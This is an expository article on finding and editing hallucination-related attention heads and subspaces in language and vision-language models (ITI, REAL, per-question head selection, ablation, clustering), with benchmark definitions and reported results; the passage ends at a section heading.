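# Editing hallucination-related subspaces in language models while preserving instruction-following

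## What is being edited, and what counts as a hallucination?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers call the resulting text a hallucination if it is false or makes claims that the document in the prompt does not support. One way to reduce hallucinations in a trained model is to find internal components whose behaviour correlates with these errors, then change those components or the numbers they produce. This requires access to the model's internals, so most of this work uses models with public weights and roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters. The same components may also help the model do what the user asked, so an edit that improves accuracy could also make answers vaguer or cause the model to miss instructions.

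### One token's path through a layer

These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. When a model reads the prompt "The capital of France is", it turns the last token, "is", into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An "activation" is any vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position.

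Each layer makes two additions. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing x for the stream at one token, the equations in Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, come to:

x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix to get a shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It then takes a weighted average of these shorter vectors, giving more weight to tokens that match the current one well, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to full width. When a head at "is" puts most of its weight on "France", it adds information about France to the stream at "is". The heads in a layer run in parallel, and the model sums their outputs.

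FFN is the feed-forward block, which processes each token position separately. It computes a hidden list of numbers, typically four times as long as the stream's vector, and each entry is a neuron. The block multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's fixed vector and adds up the products. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "is" into a probability for every possible next token, ideally with "Paris" as the most likely.

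An edit can act at four points on this path. The narrowest is often a head's output before it joins the stream, because the other heads in the layer keep their own contributions. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) adds a vector at this point to a few selected heads. An edit to the residual stream has a wider effect, since every later component takes its input from the changed sum, and the change stays there unless a later component removes it. A third option is to rescale single neurons, as *H-Neurons* (2025) does. A factor of 0 silences a neuron and a factor of 2 doubles its effect. The fourth is to change the stored weights, which applies the edit to every prompt and needs no extra code when the model runs. The other kinds of edit can sometimes be made as weight changes too. Li and colleagues, for example, add the same vector at every token, so they could write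 it into the layer's bias terms (constants that the layer adds anyway) and release the result as an ordinary model.

### Directions, subspaces, projections and probes

Here h is the activation at whichever point the edit acts. A direction is a vector v in the same space, usually scaled to length 1, and the dot product v·h measures how much of v the activation contains. A subspace is the set of all vectors a₁b₁ + … + aᵣbᵣ made by scaling the directions b₁ to bᵣ and adding them.

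Projection splits an activation h into the part inside a subspace and the part outside it. If the directions that span the subspace have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, they can form the columns of a matrix B, and the projection matrix is P = BBᵀ. Then Ph is the inside part and h − Ph is the rest. For h = (3, 4, 5) and the subspace of the first two coordinates, Ph is (3, 4, 0) and the rest is (0, 0, 5). An edit can delete the inside part, keep only that part, or alter it and add back the unchanged rest. The last option preserves the outside part at the edited layer, but Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that such local guarantees do not carry through to the model's decisions, because the remaining layers still run on the altered sum.

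A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. It usually computes p = sigmoid(θ·h), where h is the activation vector and the sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ until p is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Since θ is a direction in activation space, it is a candidate for editing, but one direction may not be enough. Li and colleagues trained a second probe whose θ had to be orthogonal to the first, and it still did better than chance. They concluded that truth lies in a subspace rather than only along a single line.

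### Two ways of being wrong

Huang opens with an example that separates the two kinds of hallucination. A passage names the previous holder of an office, and a question asks who holds it now. A model that copies the name is faithful to the passage but factually wrong, while one that gives the newer name from its training is correct but unsupported by the passage. If the question had been who held the office *according to the document*, the copied name would have been correct.

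The usual names for the two failures come from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023). A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or has no basis in them, such as crediting Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the supplied text, the user's request or the model's own earlier words. The survey's examples of this second type include a summary that changes the source of the Nile from the Great Lakes region to "mountain ranges", and a solution that goes from 2x = 8 to x = 3. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adopts the same division.

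This difference matters when choosing an edit. If researchers strengthen the heads that copy from the passage, the model's answers to the office question become more faithful to the passage but more often false. Strengthening whatever carries remembered facts makes those answers less faithful but more often true, and it will hurt performance on any task where the model is supposed to follow the passage.

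*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that this division confuses the source of an error with the standard for judging it. For example, if the context says Google was founded in 2001 and a model answers 1998, the answer is true but the model has still made a reading error. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) leave factual error out of the definition. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the prompt or the model's training data. A model whose training data end in September 2023 is therefore out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games. They separate the two because the remedies differ. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, but correcting an outdated fact requires new information. If an office changed hands after training ended, shifting the activations cannot supply the new holder's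 name. At most, an edit can make the model hedge or decline to answer.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) get around this dispute by asking evaluators to specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world is available to the model) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false under those choices, while a claim that nobody can check counts as unknown. The copied office-holder, for example, is correct if the policy gives precedence to the passage but a hallucination if it gives precedence to the world. A reported 40% drop in hallucinations is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies its reference world and conflict policy.

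### Three things called instruction-following

The first is doing what the user asked. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and is told that the capital of France is Paris, which is true but isn't a translation. To measure this, a person or a machine has to judge whether the answer addresses the request.

The second is obeying constraints that a program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard test, IFEval, which has 541 prompts and covers 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas, putting the whole output in JSON, or ending with an exact phrase. Strict accuracy checks the unmodified response. Loose accuracy also accepts a response that passes after the program removes bold and italic marks,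 the first line or the last line, so an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" doesn't cause a failure. Both are reported per instruction and per prompt, and a prompt counts as passed only if the response satisfies every instruction in it. In 2023, GPT-4's strict accuracy was 83.6% per instruction and 76.9% per prompt, and its loose accuracy was 85.4% and 79.3%.

IFEval produces four scores, so a bare "IFEval score" is ambiguous. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026), for example, reports the average of all four. The gap between the strict and loose scores can help show what an edit changed. If the edited model starts to add a closing line of caution, it will fail "finish with this exact phrase" on the strict check but may pass on the loose one. IFEval also does not check whether a response is true, so one with a wrong date and the right number of words passes. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026)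 lists later tests with more varied and complex constraints, including FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench, but the practice of checking by program has lasted.

The third is going along with a false premise. Bang and colleagues asked models about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and measured how often the models answered as though these things were real. The average rate ranged from 6.9% for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct to 86.4% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. A model that invents opening hours for the bookstore is doing what the user asked, and *H-Neurons* groups this sort of behaviour under over-compliance, meaning compliance at the expense of truth, safety or integrity.

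An edit against hallucination may reduce the third behaviour but should leave the first two alone. A user who asks where Sherlock Holmes lives, or who wants a story set in an invented city, has not made a mistake, and a model that replies with a correction has failed at the first sense. Some definitions of hallucination also include failures to follow instructions. *HAD* (2025), a scheme for classifying hallucinations, counts a missed length or format requirement as a faithfulness hallucination. Under that definition, a drop in IFEval accuracy is a rise in hallucination, and a paper could not report success against faithfulness errors if its model got worse at word limits. Most faithfulness tests score only agreement with a passage, so faithfulness scores and IFEval accuracy can and do diverge.

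### The recurring measures

TruthfulQA is the test most often used in this literature. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, which some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. Lin and colleagues note that a model that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect truth score, even though its answers would be uninformative.

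So a model can raise its truth score by answering fewer questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 truthfully and 40 falsely, and an edit then makes it decline half of them at random. It now gives 30 true answers, 20 false ones and 50 refusals. Its truth score rises from 60% to 80% because refusals count as truthful, but 40% of its answers are still false, and the user has lost 30 true ones. An edit that made the model decline only the questions it would have answered falsely would be a real gain, but a higher truth score alone doesn't show which kind of edit was made.

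The joint score detects this problem by measuring how often answers are both true and informative. In the original experiments, the best GPT-3 model was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, while humans scored 94% and 87%. A similar but milder gap appears after editing. Li and colleagues raised the truth score of Vicuna, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, from 55.6% to 88.6%, and its joint score from 51.5% to 74.0%. They compute the joint score as truth multiplied by informativeness, which implies that informativeness fell from about 93% to about 84%.

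The joint score can also mislead by rising when truthfulness falls. Huang cites results for DoLa, a method that picks tokens by comparing the predictions of an early and a late layer. On LLaMA-33B, DoLa raised the share of answers judged both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share judged true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The gain came from informativeness, which rose from 69.0% to 92.4%. Joint scores from papers that calculate them differently should not be ranked together, because multiplying truth by informativeness for the unedited model would give 43%, well above the 31.7% of answers that passed both tests.

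TruthfulQA also has multiple-choice versions, in which the model writes nothing and researchers read off the probability it assigns to ready-made answers. MC1 sets one correct answer against several wrong ones and asks whether the correct one gets the highest probability. MC2 uses several correct answers and takes their share of the total:

MC2 = (probability of the true answers) ÷ (probability of all the answers, true and false)

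The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA does not automatically reward declining to answer, but it has other problems. Bang and colleagues reviewed the MC1 questions that Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct failed and found that its answers to more than 200 of them, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. A model can also assign a wrong option the highest probability because the option's tone is closer to how the model normally writes. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice test without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, and judged that past results were probably valid. The weakness they describe arises mainly when a model sees all the options together and can look for the odd one out. Studies that score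 each answer separately are less exposed to it, though a probe trained on these answers might still pick up their writers' habits of phrasing.

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects across the sciences, humanities and social sciences, and editing papers often use it to check that an edit has preserved general knowledge. Bang and colleagues note reports that MMLU and TruthfulQA have probably leaked into training data. MMLU's format is a larger limitation here, because choosing among four options does not require a model to stay on topic when answering an open-ended request or to keep to a word limit. An unchanged MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that an edit has preserved instruction-following.

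## How are the responsible attention heads found?

LLaMA-7B, the model in many of these experiments, has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and most methods edit only a few dozen of them. Researchers score every head and select those with the highest scores. A probe score is a probe's accuracy at telling true answers from false ones using only the head's output. An attention score is the weight the head puts on relevant tokens, such as those in the sentence of a passage that contains the answer. Some researchers multiply this weight by a gradient, an estimate of how much the answer would change if the weight changed, and call the result attention saliency. An ablation score is how much the answer changes when researchers switch the head off.

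These scores can disagree completely, as in this invented example. A passage gives the year in which a clinic opened, a question asks for the year, and the model gives the right year a probability of 0.40. Four of its heads have the following made-up measurements, with each head's rank in brackets:

| Head | Probe accuracy | Attention to the year in the passage | Probability of the right year with the head off |
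|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% (1) | 5% (3) | 0.39 (3) |
| B | 61% (3) | 70% (1) | 0.25 (2) |
| C | 54% (4) | 45% (2) | 0.40 (4) |
| D | 70% (2) | 2% (4) | 0.60 (1) |

A's output differs clearly between true and false answers, but other heads carry the same information, so removing A hardly changes the answer. B copies the year from the passage. C also attends to the year, so it ranks second by attention, but it would rank last by saliency because it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. D adds a wrong year that the model learned in training, so the right year becomes more likely when D is turned off. Only the last column shows that an edit should strengthen B and weaken D. A might still be worth editing, since a large enough change to its output could alter the answer even though removing A hardly does.

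### Inference-time intervention

Picking attention heads with probes and then steering them comes from inference-time intervention (ITI). Li and colleagues started from the finding that a probe on LLaMA-7B's activations could judge TruthfulQA answers about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model could answer the questions. They took this to mean that the model contains information its answers don't reflect.

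To find the heads involved, they turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false. They ran every pair through the model and recorded each head's output at the last token. Then they trained one probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many probes scored near 50%, which is chance. The best, for the 18th head in layer 14, reached 83.3%, and the heads with high probe accuracy were mostly in the early and middle layers. Because the data was split by pair, answers to the same question could appear in both the training and test sets, which may inflate the accuracies a little.

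The edit uses only the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, Li and colleagues average its output over the true answers and over the false answers, and take the vector from the false average to the true one. With this vector scaled to length 1 and written θ, the head's output z becomes

z′ = z + α σ θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of that head's outputs along θ, and α is a strength the researcher sets by hand. Multiplying by σ shifts each chosen head's output by the same number of that head's own standard deviations. The model repeats the addition for each new token. Li and colleagues tried many settings on 81 of the questions and chose K = 48 and α = 15. A shift of 15 standard deviations takes a head's output far outside its usual range, so side effects would not be surprising. As α grows, the joint score for true and informative answers rises, then falls because the model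 replies "I have no comment" to more and more questions.

In the comparison of directions on LLaMA-7B, where the best α was 20, the joint score rose from 30.5% to 42.3% and the truth score from 31.6% to 45.1%. Cross-entropy on ordinary web text, used to measure damage elsewhere, rose from 2.16 to 2.41. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each actual next token. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the edited model gives the actual next token about 22% less probability on (geometric) average.

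The same comparison shows that probes are more useful for choosing heads than for choosing directions. When Li and colleagues shifted activations along the probe's direction instead of the difference between the class averages, the joint score was only 34.8%, not far above the 31.2% from a random direction. The probe's direction best separates the two classes, but it can leave out much of the difference between their averages.

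On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions, ITI raised the joint score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The heads and directions from TruthfulQA also slightly raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on other multiple-choice tests, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. On TruthfulQA itself, when each method could use only 5% of the questions, the much simpler method of putting worked examples in the prompt reached a joint score of 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for ITI and 51.4% for both together.

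### How much the choice of heads matters

Li and colleagues also tried editing all 1,024 heads, but the best strength was only 5 and the joint score only 35.4%. In another variant, they ignored head boundaries and edited the individual coordinates that mattered most to one large probe. This gave a higher truth score, 55.3%, but a joint score of 39.2% and a cross-entropy of 4.01, which indicates severe damage. Editing a few whole heads therefore allows a stronger edit before the model's text deteriorates.

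That result doesn't show that the probes picked the right heads, because any 48 heads might have done as well. The necessary control is a random choice, and Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, ran one on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They kept the steering vectors the same and changed only the rule for choosing heads:

| Heads chosen by | Joint score | Truth score | MC1 |
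|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.0 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| Random choice | 65.8 | 71.9 | 40.2 |
| Probe accuracy (ITI) | 69.0 | 79.8 | 41.1 |
| Bias-based score | 52.2 | 65.9 | 39.5 |
| Per-question score | 74.2 | 82.3 | 46.3 |

Editing random heads raised the joint score by 3.8 points, compared with 7.0 for probe-chosen heads, so more than half of that gain did not depend on finding special heads. The probes had a larger advantage on the truth score, which rose by 10.3 points with probe-chosen heads and 2.4 with random ones. The gap is smaller on the joint score because informativeness fell slightly with the probe-chosen heads and, judging by the ratio of the two scores, rose slightly with the random ones. A poor selection rule can leave the model worse than no edit, as the bias-based rule did by almost 10 points.

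### Heads that a linear probe misses

A linear probe separates true from false outputs with a single flat boundary. If a head's outputs for true answers form two clumps with the false ones in between, no flat boundary can separate true from false, and the head scores near chance even though its output is informative. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) replaces the linear probe with a small network that can find such patterns.

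The method trains a separate network for each head. An encoder compresses the head's output at the last token and cuts the result into eight segments. It then replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of 32 vectors, so the head's output becomes a string of eight code numbers. A decoder is trained to rebuild the original output from those codes, so they must keep most of its content. A second training term pulls together the codes of answers with the same label and pushes apart those of answers with different labels. This is meant to make some codes represent what distinguishes true answers from false ones, and others represent everything else.

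Two more small networks learn which code strings are typical of true answers and which are typical of false ones. For a new answer, the log of the ratio between the two likelihoods indicates which kind it resembles. The head's final score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher ratio than a randomly chosen false one. Zhan and colleagues take the top 48 heads and add a mean-difference vector to each, as in ITI, but multiply it by the head's score divided by the best head's score, so lower-scoring heads get a smaller vector. Training takes about 50 seconds per head, or roughly 14 hours for 1,024 heads one after another, though the networks can train in parallel.

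In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 48 heads from this method and the 48 from ITI barely overlap. The MC1 (multiple-choice) scores on TruthfulQA were as follows:

| Model | No edit | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 26.9 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 35.4 | 35.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
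| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

The headline claim is that REAL improves on ITI by up to 81.5% in relative terms. That figure comes from the last row, where ITI had made the model much worse. REAL's gain over the unedited model there was 4.2 points, or about 10%. REAL improved all seven models, by 3.3 to 12.4 points over their unedited scores, while ITI lowered the scores of four.

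Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI failed on the newer models because of grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share part of their computation. This can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct has the same design and Liao and colleagues found that ITI raised its MC1 score by 2 points. Differences in tuning may partly explain why the results differ.

Tuning also affects how much of the improvement can be attributed to head selection. On Llama2-7B-Chat, with 48 heads, ITI scored 35.2 at a moderate strength, its best setting, up from 32.8 in the main comparison. Zhan and colleagues got 38.1 at the best strength with their own heads and equal pushes, and 42.8 when they weighted the pushes by head score. About 3 points of the gain over tuned ITI therefore came from picking different heads, and the rest from weighting them. When they edited all 1,024 heads with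 equal pushes, the score fell to 17.8, well below that of the unedited model.

The free-text results support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a GPT-5-mini judge rated 80.6% of answers truthful and 39.8% informative with REAL, 76.1% and 22.7% with no edit, and 57.5% and 25.8% with ITI. When asked to name the villainous Gremlin (Stripe), the unedited model had no comment, the ITI-edited model answered "Harry Futterman", and the REAL-edited model declined to answer and explained why. The same judge found only 5.3% of unedited Llama2-7B-Chat answers informative, which is strangely low beside the 89.2% that Liao and colleagues report for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, so their joint scores and those in *REAL* clearly aren't on the same scale.

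### Choosing heads for each question

ITI and REAL both fix the list of heads in advance. Liao and colleagues argue that different questions take different routes through the model, so the best heads to edit differ too. For each training question they collect the outputs of a head on the question's true answers and on its false answers, and compute

s = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² ÷ (v₊ + v₋ + ε)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two groups, v₊ and v₋ measure each group's spread around its average, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A head scores highly if its outputs for true and false answers form two tight groups that are far apart. TruthfulQA averages about three true and four false answers per question, so each score is computed from very few points and must be noisy.

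A new question has no labelled answers, so nobody can compute s for it directly. Liao and colleagues train a small network to predict s from a head's activation, run it on every head when a question arrives, and edit the 48 heads with the highest predictions. With plain mean-difference vectors, this method gave the joint score of 74.2% in the comparison above. The chosen heads were spread more widely across the layers than ITI's, which were concentrated in layers 10 to 18.

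The full method also adjusts the direction for each question. A second network starts from the mean-difference vector and changes it. Its training rewards changes that make true answers likelier than false ones, and the best answer likelier than the merely true ones. The two parts contribute very unequally:

| Version | Joint score | MC1 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.0 | 39.1 |
| Per-question heads only | 74.2 | 46.3 |
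| Per-question directions only | 83.3 | 61.3 |
| Both | 85.1 | 63.3 |

Once the direction is fitted to each question, choosing the heads per question as well adds only 1.8 points to the joint score. The full method beat every rival that Liao and colleagues tested. The best rival reached 78.5%, and worked examples in the prompt reached 66.4%. Informativeness rose from 89.2% to 95%, so the method's gain didn't come from refusals. Raising the number of edited heads from 16 to 48 lifted the joint score from 77.5% to 85.1%, and raising it to 96 added little more.

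Much of the gain is specific to the training data. After training on TruthfulQA, the method raised MC1 by 24.2 points on TruthfulQA but by only 5.2 on Natural Questions and 3.7 on TriviaQA. The selection of heads in general may also depend on the training data. *One SPACE to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a different precaution, which uses separate probes for factual and faithfulness errors and edits only the heads that rank highly on both.

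### Reading the attention weights

Probes need labelled answers and a training run for every head. Using attention weights takes less work, because the model computes them anyway. In text models, *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) found a small set of heads that give more weight to the previous token when the answer is correct. Averaging over all the heads in a layer largely hid the pattern.

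Researchers have found conflicting evidence about how small and stable these sets of heads are. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) treats tokens as points in a network linked by attention and measures how far the response lies from the prompt. By this measure, the same four heads in Mistral-7B and the same three in Llama-2-7B separated hallucinated from supported answers on three datasets. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) used another measure and found a signal spread over many heads, strongest in the middle layers. A few heads recurred across datasets, but removing any one of them had little effect on performance. The same layer and head number rarely came up in two model families, which is expected because heads at the same position in separately trained models have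 no special relation. Researchers therefore have to make a new list for every model family.

A further weakness is that an attention weight shows where a head takes information from but not whether that information affects the answer. Many heads put most of their weight on an "attention sink", a token that attracts attention while contributing little content. Attention saliency corrects for this. If A(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j, and L is a loss that measures how wrong the output is, a common form is

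saliency(i, j) = |A(i, j) × ∂L/∂A(i, j)|

Saliency, the product of an attention weight and its gradient, estimates how much the loss would change if the connection were removed. If the loss L changed linearly as the weight A(i, j) fell to zero, removing the connection would change L by exactly −A(i, j) × ∂L/∂A(i, j). One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every connection at once. The estimate becomes less accurate as the true effect becomes less linear, for example when another head would compensate for the removed connection.

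The meaning of a saliency score depends on the loss. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), L is the loss of a probe that detects hallucinations, and the scores are averaged over all the heads in a layer. They show which connections the detector relies on, such as those from the question to the answer, so they can't be used directly to decide which heads to edit. *HICD* (2025) uses the loss on the answers and ranks each head by the average size of ∂L/∂z, where z is the head's output. This formula leaves out the multiplication by the output and ignores the sign. A high score therefore means that the answer is sensitive to the head, and a head that keeps sentences grammatical could score as highly as one that introduces errors. *HICD* scatters the attention of these heads, rather than steering them towards truth, to produce a second, more error-prone set of predictions. It then favours tokens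 that the normal model scores higher than the impaired one does.

### Suppressing heads in models that read images

Vision-language models allow a cleaner test of attention scores, because the image occupies a known block of tokens and anyone can check whether an object in a caption is in the picture. In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked the heads in each layer of LLaVA-7B by their total attention to the image. They then suppressed 15% of the heads, about five per layer, and compared the results of choosing those with the most image attention, those with the least, and a random selection.

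Removing the high-attention heads made the model hallucinate about twice as often. Removing the low-attention heads made it hallucinate much less, but also shortened its captions and lowered their F1 score, which penalizes both naming absent objects and leaving out present ones. Part of the improvement may come from the model describing less, since a caption that names fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. A model can similarly avoid false answers on TruthfulQA by answering "No comment". A user who asked for a detailed description would consider the shorter captions a failure.

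Yang and colleagues blame the quota. When they ranked all heads in a single list instead of layer by layer, the 50 worst were bunched in a few layers, so taking 15% from every layer removes many heads that work properly. Their own method looks for layers whose attention is spread unusually thinly over the image, and within those layers picks the heads with little image attention. It then repairs these heads instead of silencing them, by mixing in the attention pattern of the layer's best head:

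A_new = γ A_best + (1 − γ) A

where γ sets how much of the best head's pattern to use. Yang and colleagues report up to 53% fewer hallucinations on captioning benchmarks, while the model generates text about 8% more slowly.

Low attention to the image isn't a reliable sign of hallucination in every head, however. In MiniGPT-4, Yang and colleagues found that every head gave more attention to the image when the model wrote a real object than when it wrote a hallucinated one. But *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports, across several models and tasks, that even within a single setting the same attention feature goes with hallucination in some heads and with correct answers in others. Position could explain some of the disagreement. If hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, when more text competes for attention, all heads would give the image less weight at those points,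 whatever their role.

*Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) applied gradient-based saliency to LLaVA-1.5 and found that severe attention sinks were strongly associated with hallucination. But removing the tokens that attract the most attention also removes image regions that the model needs.

### Switching heads off one at a time

Ablation measures a head's effect directly by removing it. Zheng and colleagues distinguish this from activation patching, which replaces the head's output with another, such as its output on a different prompt. With either method, the researcher has to compare errors with correct output, because removing an important head can make correct words less likely as well as hallucinated ones. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) does this by recording how each token's probability changes when a head is removed, and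 comparing hallucinated tokens with the rest. A head scores highly if its effect on the hallucinated tokens is larger and more consistent.

Testing 1,024 heads by ablation at every token of a 100-token caption takes over 100,000 runs of the model. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) avoid most of these runs by combining two scores. They first rank the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B by how much their attention to the image drops around hallucinated words, and then ablate only the top-ranked ones, which leaves 32. They edit these with a small trained weight update and a controller that acts while the model writes. On 400 new images, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 37% to 23%, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 15.6% to 9.6%.

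Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Intervene-All-Paths*, use a shortcut that needs only one run. They take the residual stream h as it enters a layer, add a single head's output H, and convert the sum straight into token probabilities as if the model ended there:

score = log P(token | h + H) − log P(token | h)

A head's average score on real objects minus its average on hallucinated ones shows which of the two the head favours. This difference ignores what later layers do with the head's output, so it can underestimate a head that affects the answer only through those layers.

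For anyone editing heads, the most important result from Qian and colleagues is that the ranking of heads depends strongly on the format of the question. They ranked the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a test that asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. This ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with one from POPE questions about differently sampled objects, and 0.84 with one from a different set of images. When they turned the questions into multiple choice and kept the same images, the correlation fell to 0.12. They conclude that these heads mainly help the model follow the format of the question. A list of "hallucination heads" from yes-or-no questions may therefore be partly a list of heads for answering yes or no, and silencing them could damage the instruction-following that an edit is supposed to preserve.

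In tests by Qian and colleagues, AD-HH, an earlier method that finds its heads by ablation, cut the share of captions with hallucinated objects from 52.2% to 33.2% but left accuracy on POPE's randomly sampled objects unchanged at about 85%. Qian and colleagues made separate lists of heads for short answers and for captions, then silenced the heads that favoured errors and doubled the output of those that favoured truth or attended to the right part of the image. This reduced the caption figure to 26.6% and raised POPE accuracy from 85.1% to 87.2%. Separate lists only work if the answer's format is known before the model starts to write.

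## What does clustering add to the search?

ITI adds the same vector to a chosen head for every question, which works best if all errors need roughly the same correction. TruthfulQA alone has 38 categories of question, including logical falsehoods, conspiracies, misquotations and mix-ups between people who share a first name, so one vector may not suit them all.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. For half the questions, the step from the false answers to the true ones is (2, 1), and for the other half it is (−2, 1). The mean step is (0, 1), because the first coordinates cancel, even though they account for most of each step. Adding the mean leaves every activation 2 units from its target, which was about 2.24 units away to begin with. A subspace fitted to the differences would keep the first axis, but it would not determine which way to push each activation along that axis. Splitting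 the questions into these two groups before averaging recovers both steps exactly.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests when one vector is enough. Across 36 datasets of model behaviours, none of which covered hallucination, a mean-difference vector steered well when the two classes were separated along its direction and poorly when they overlapped.

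Labels rarely help to group the vectors. *Mycelium* (2026) points out that benchmarks such as SHROOM and HaluEval mark an item only as hallucinated or not. Researchers therefore use clustering algorithms, which group similar vectors without labels.

### Three clustering algorithms

K-means needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It places k centres, often on randomly chosen vectors, and assigns every vector to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats the assignment and the move until no vector changes cluster. The result depends on the starting centres, so researchers usually run it several times and keep the run with the smallest total squared distance between the vectors and their assigned centres.

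Researchers can choose the number of clusters, k, by comparing silhouette scores. A vector's silhouette score is (b − a) ÷ max(a, b), where a is its mean distance to the other vectors in its cluster and b is its mean distance to the vectors in the nearest other cluster. If a = 1 and b = 4, the score is 0.75. A score near 0 means that the vector is near the border between two clusters.

Spectral clustering first turns the vectors into a network. It gives each pair a similarity W(i, j), near 1 for close vectors and near 0 for distant ones, and computes L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix of each vector's total similarity to the others. It then finds the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) Each original vector gets one number from each eigenvector, and k-means groups the original vectors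 by these k numbers. If the network consists of k unconnected parts, all vectors in a part get the same k numbers, so k-means can easily separate the parts.

HDBSCAN groups vectors that lie in dense regions. It measures how isolated each vector is by the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, called the core distance. It then redefines the distance between two vectors as the largest of their ordinary distance and their two core distances, which moves isolated vectors further from everything else. The algorithm joins all the vectors in the shortest possible tree and cuts the links from longest to shortest, which splits the data into smaller and smaller groups. It ignores groups below a minimum size, keeps those that persist over the widest range of densities, and labels the leftover vectors as noise.

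| Algorithm | Shape of clusters | Number of clusters | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Compact and round, with similar spread | Set in advance | Forced into a cluster, whose centre they shift |
| Spectral | Any shape, if links are strong inside clusters and weak between them | Set in advance, sometimes from a gap in the eigenvalues | Forced into a cluster, or given one of their own |
| HDBSCAN | Any shape, if denser than the surroundings | Found from the data, given a minimum size | Left out as noise |

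K-means returns k clusters even when the data have no natural groups, so its clusters are not evidence of distinct kinds of error. A few hundred questions are also very few points in a space of 128 or more dimensions. The main methods below for text models use k-means, while *One SPACE to Rule Them All* uses HDBSCAN to group activations from factual and faithfulness data.

### Adding every cluster's vector

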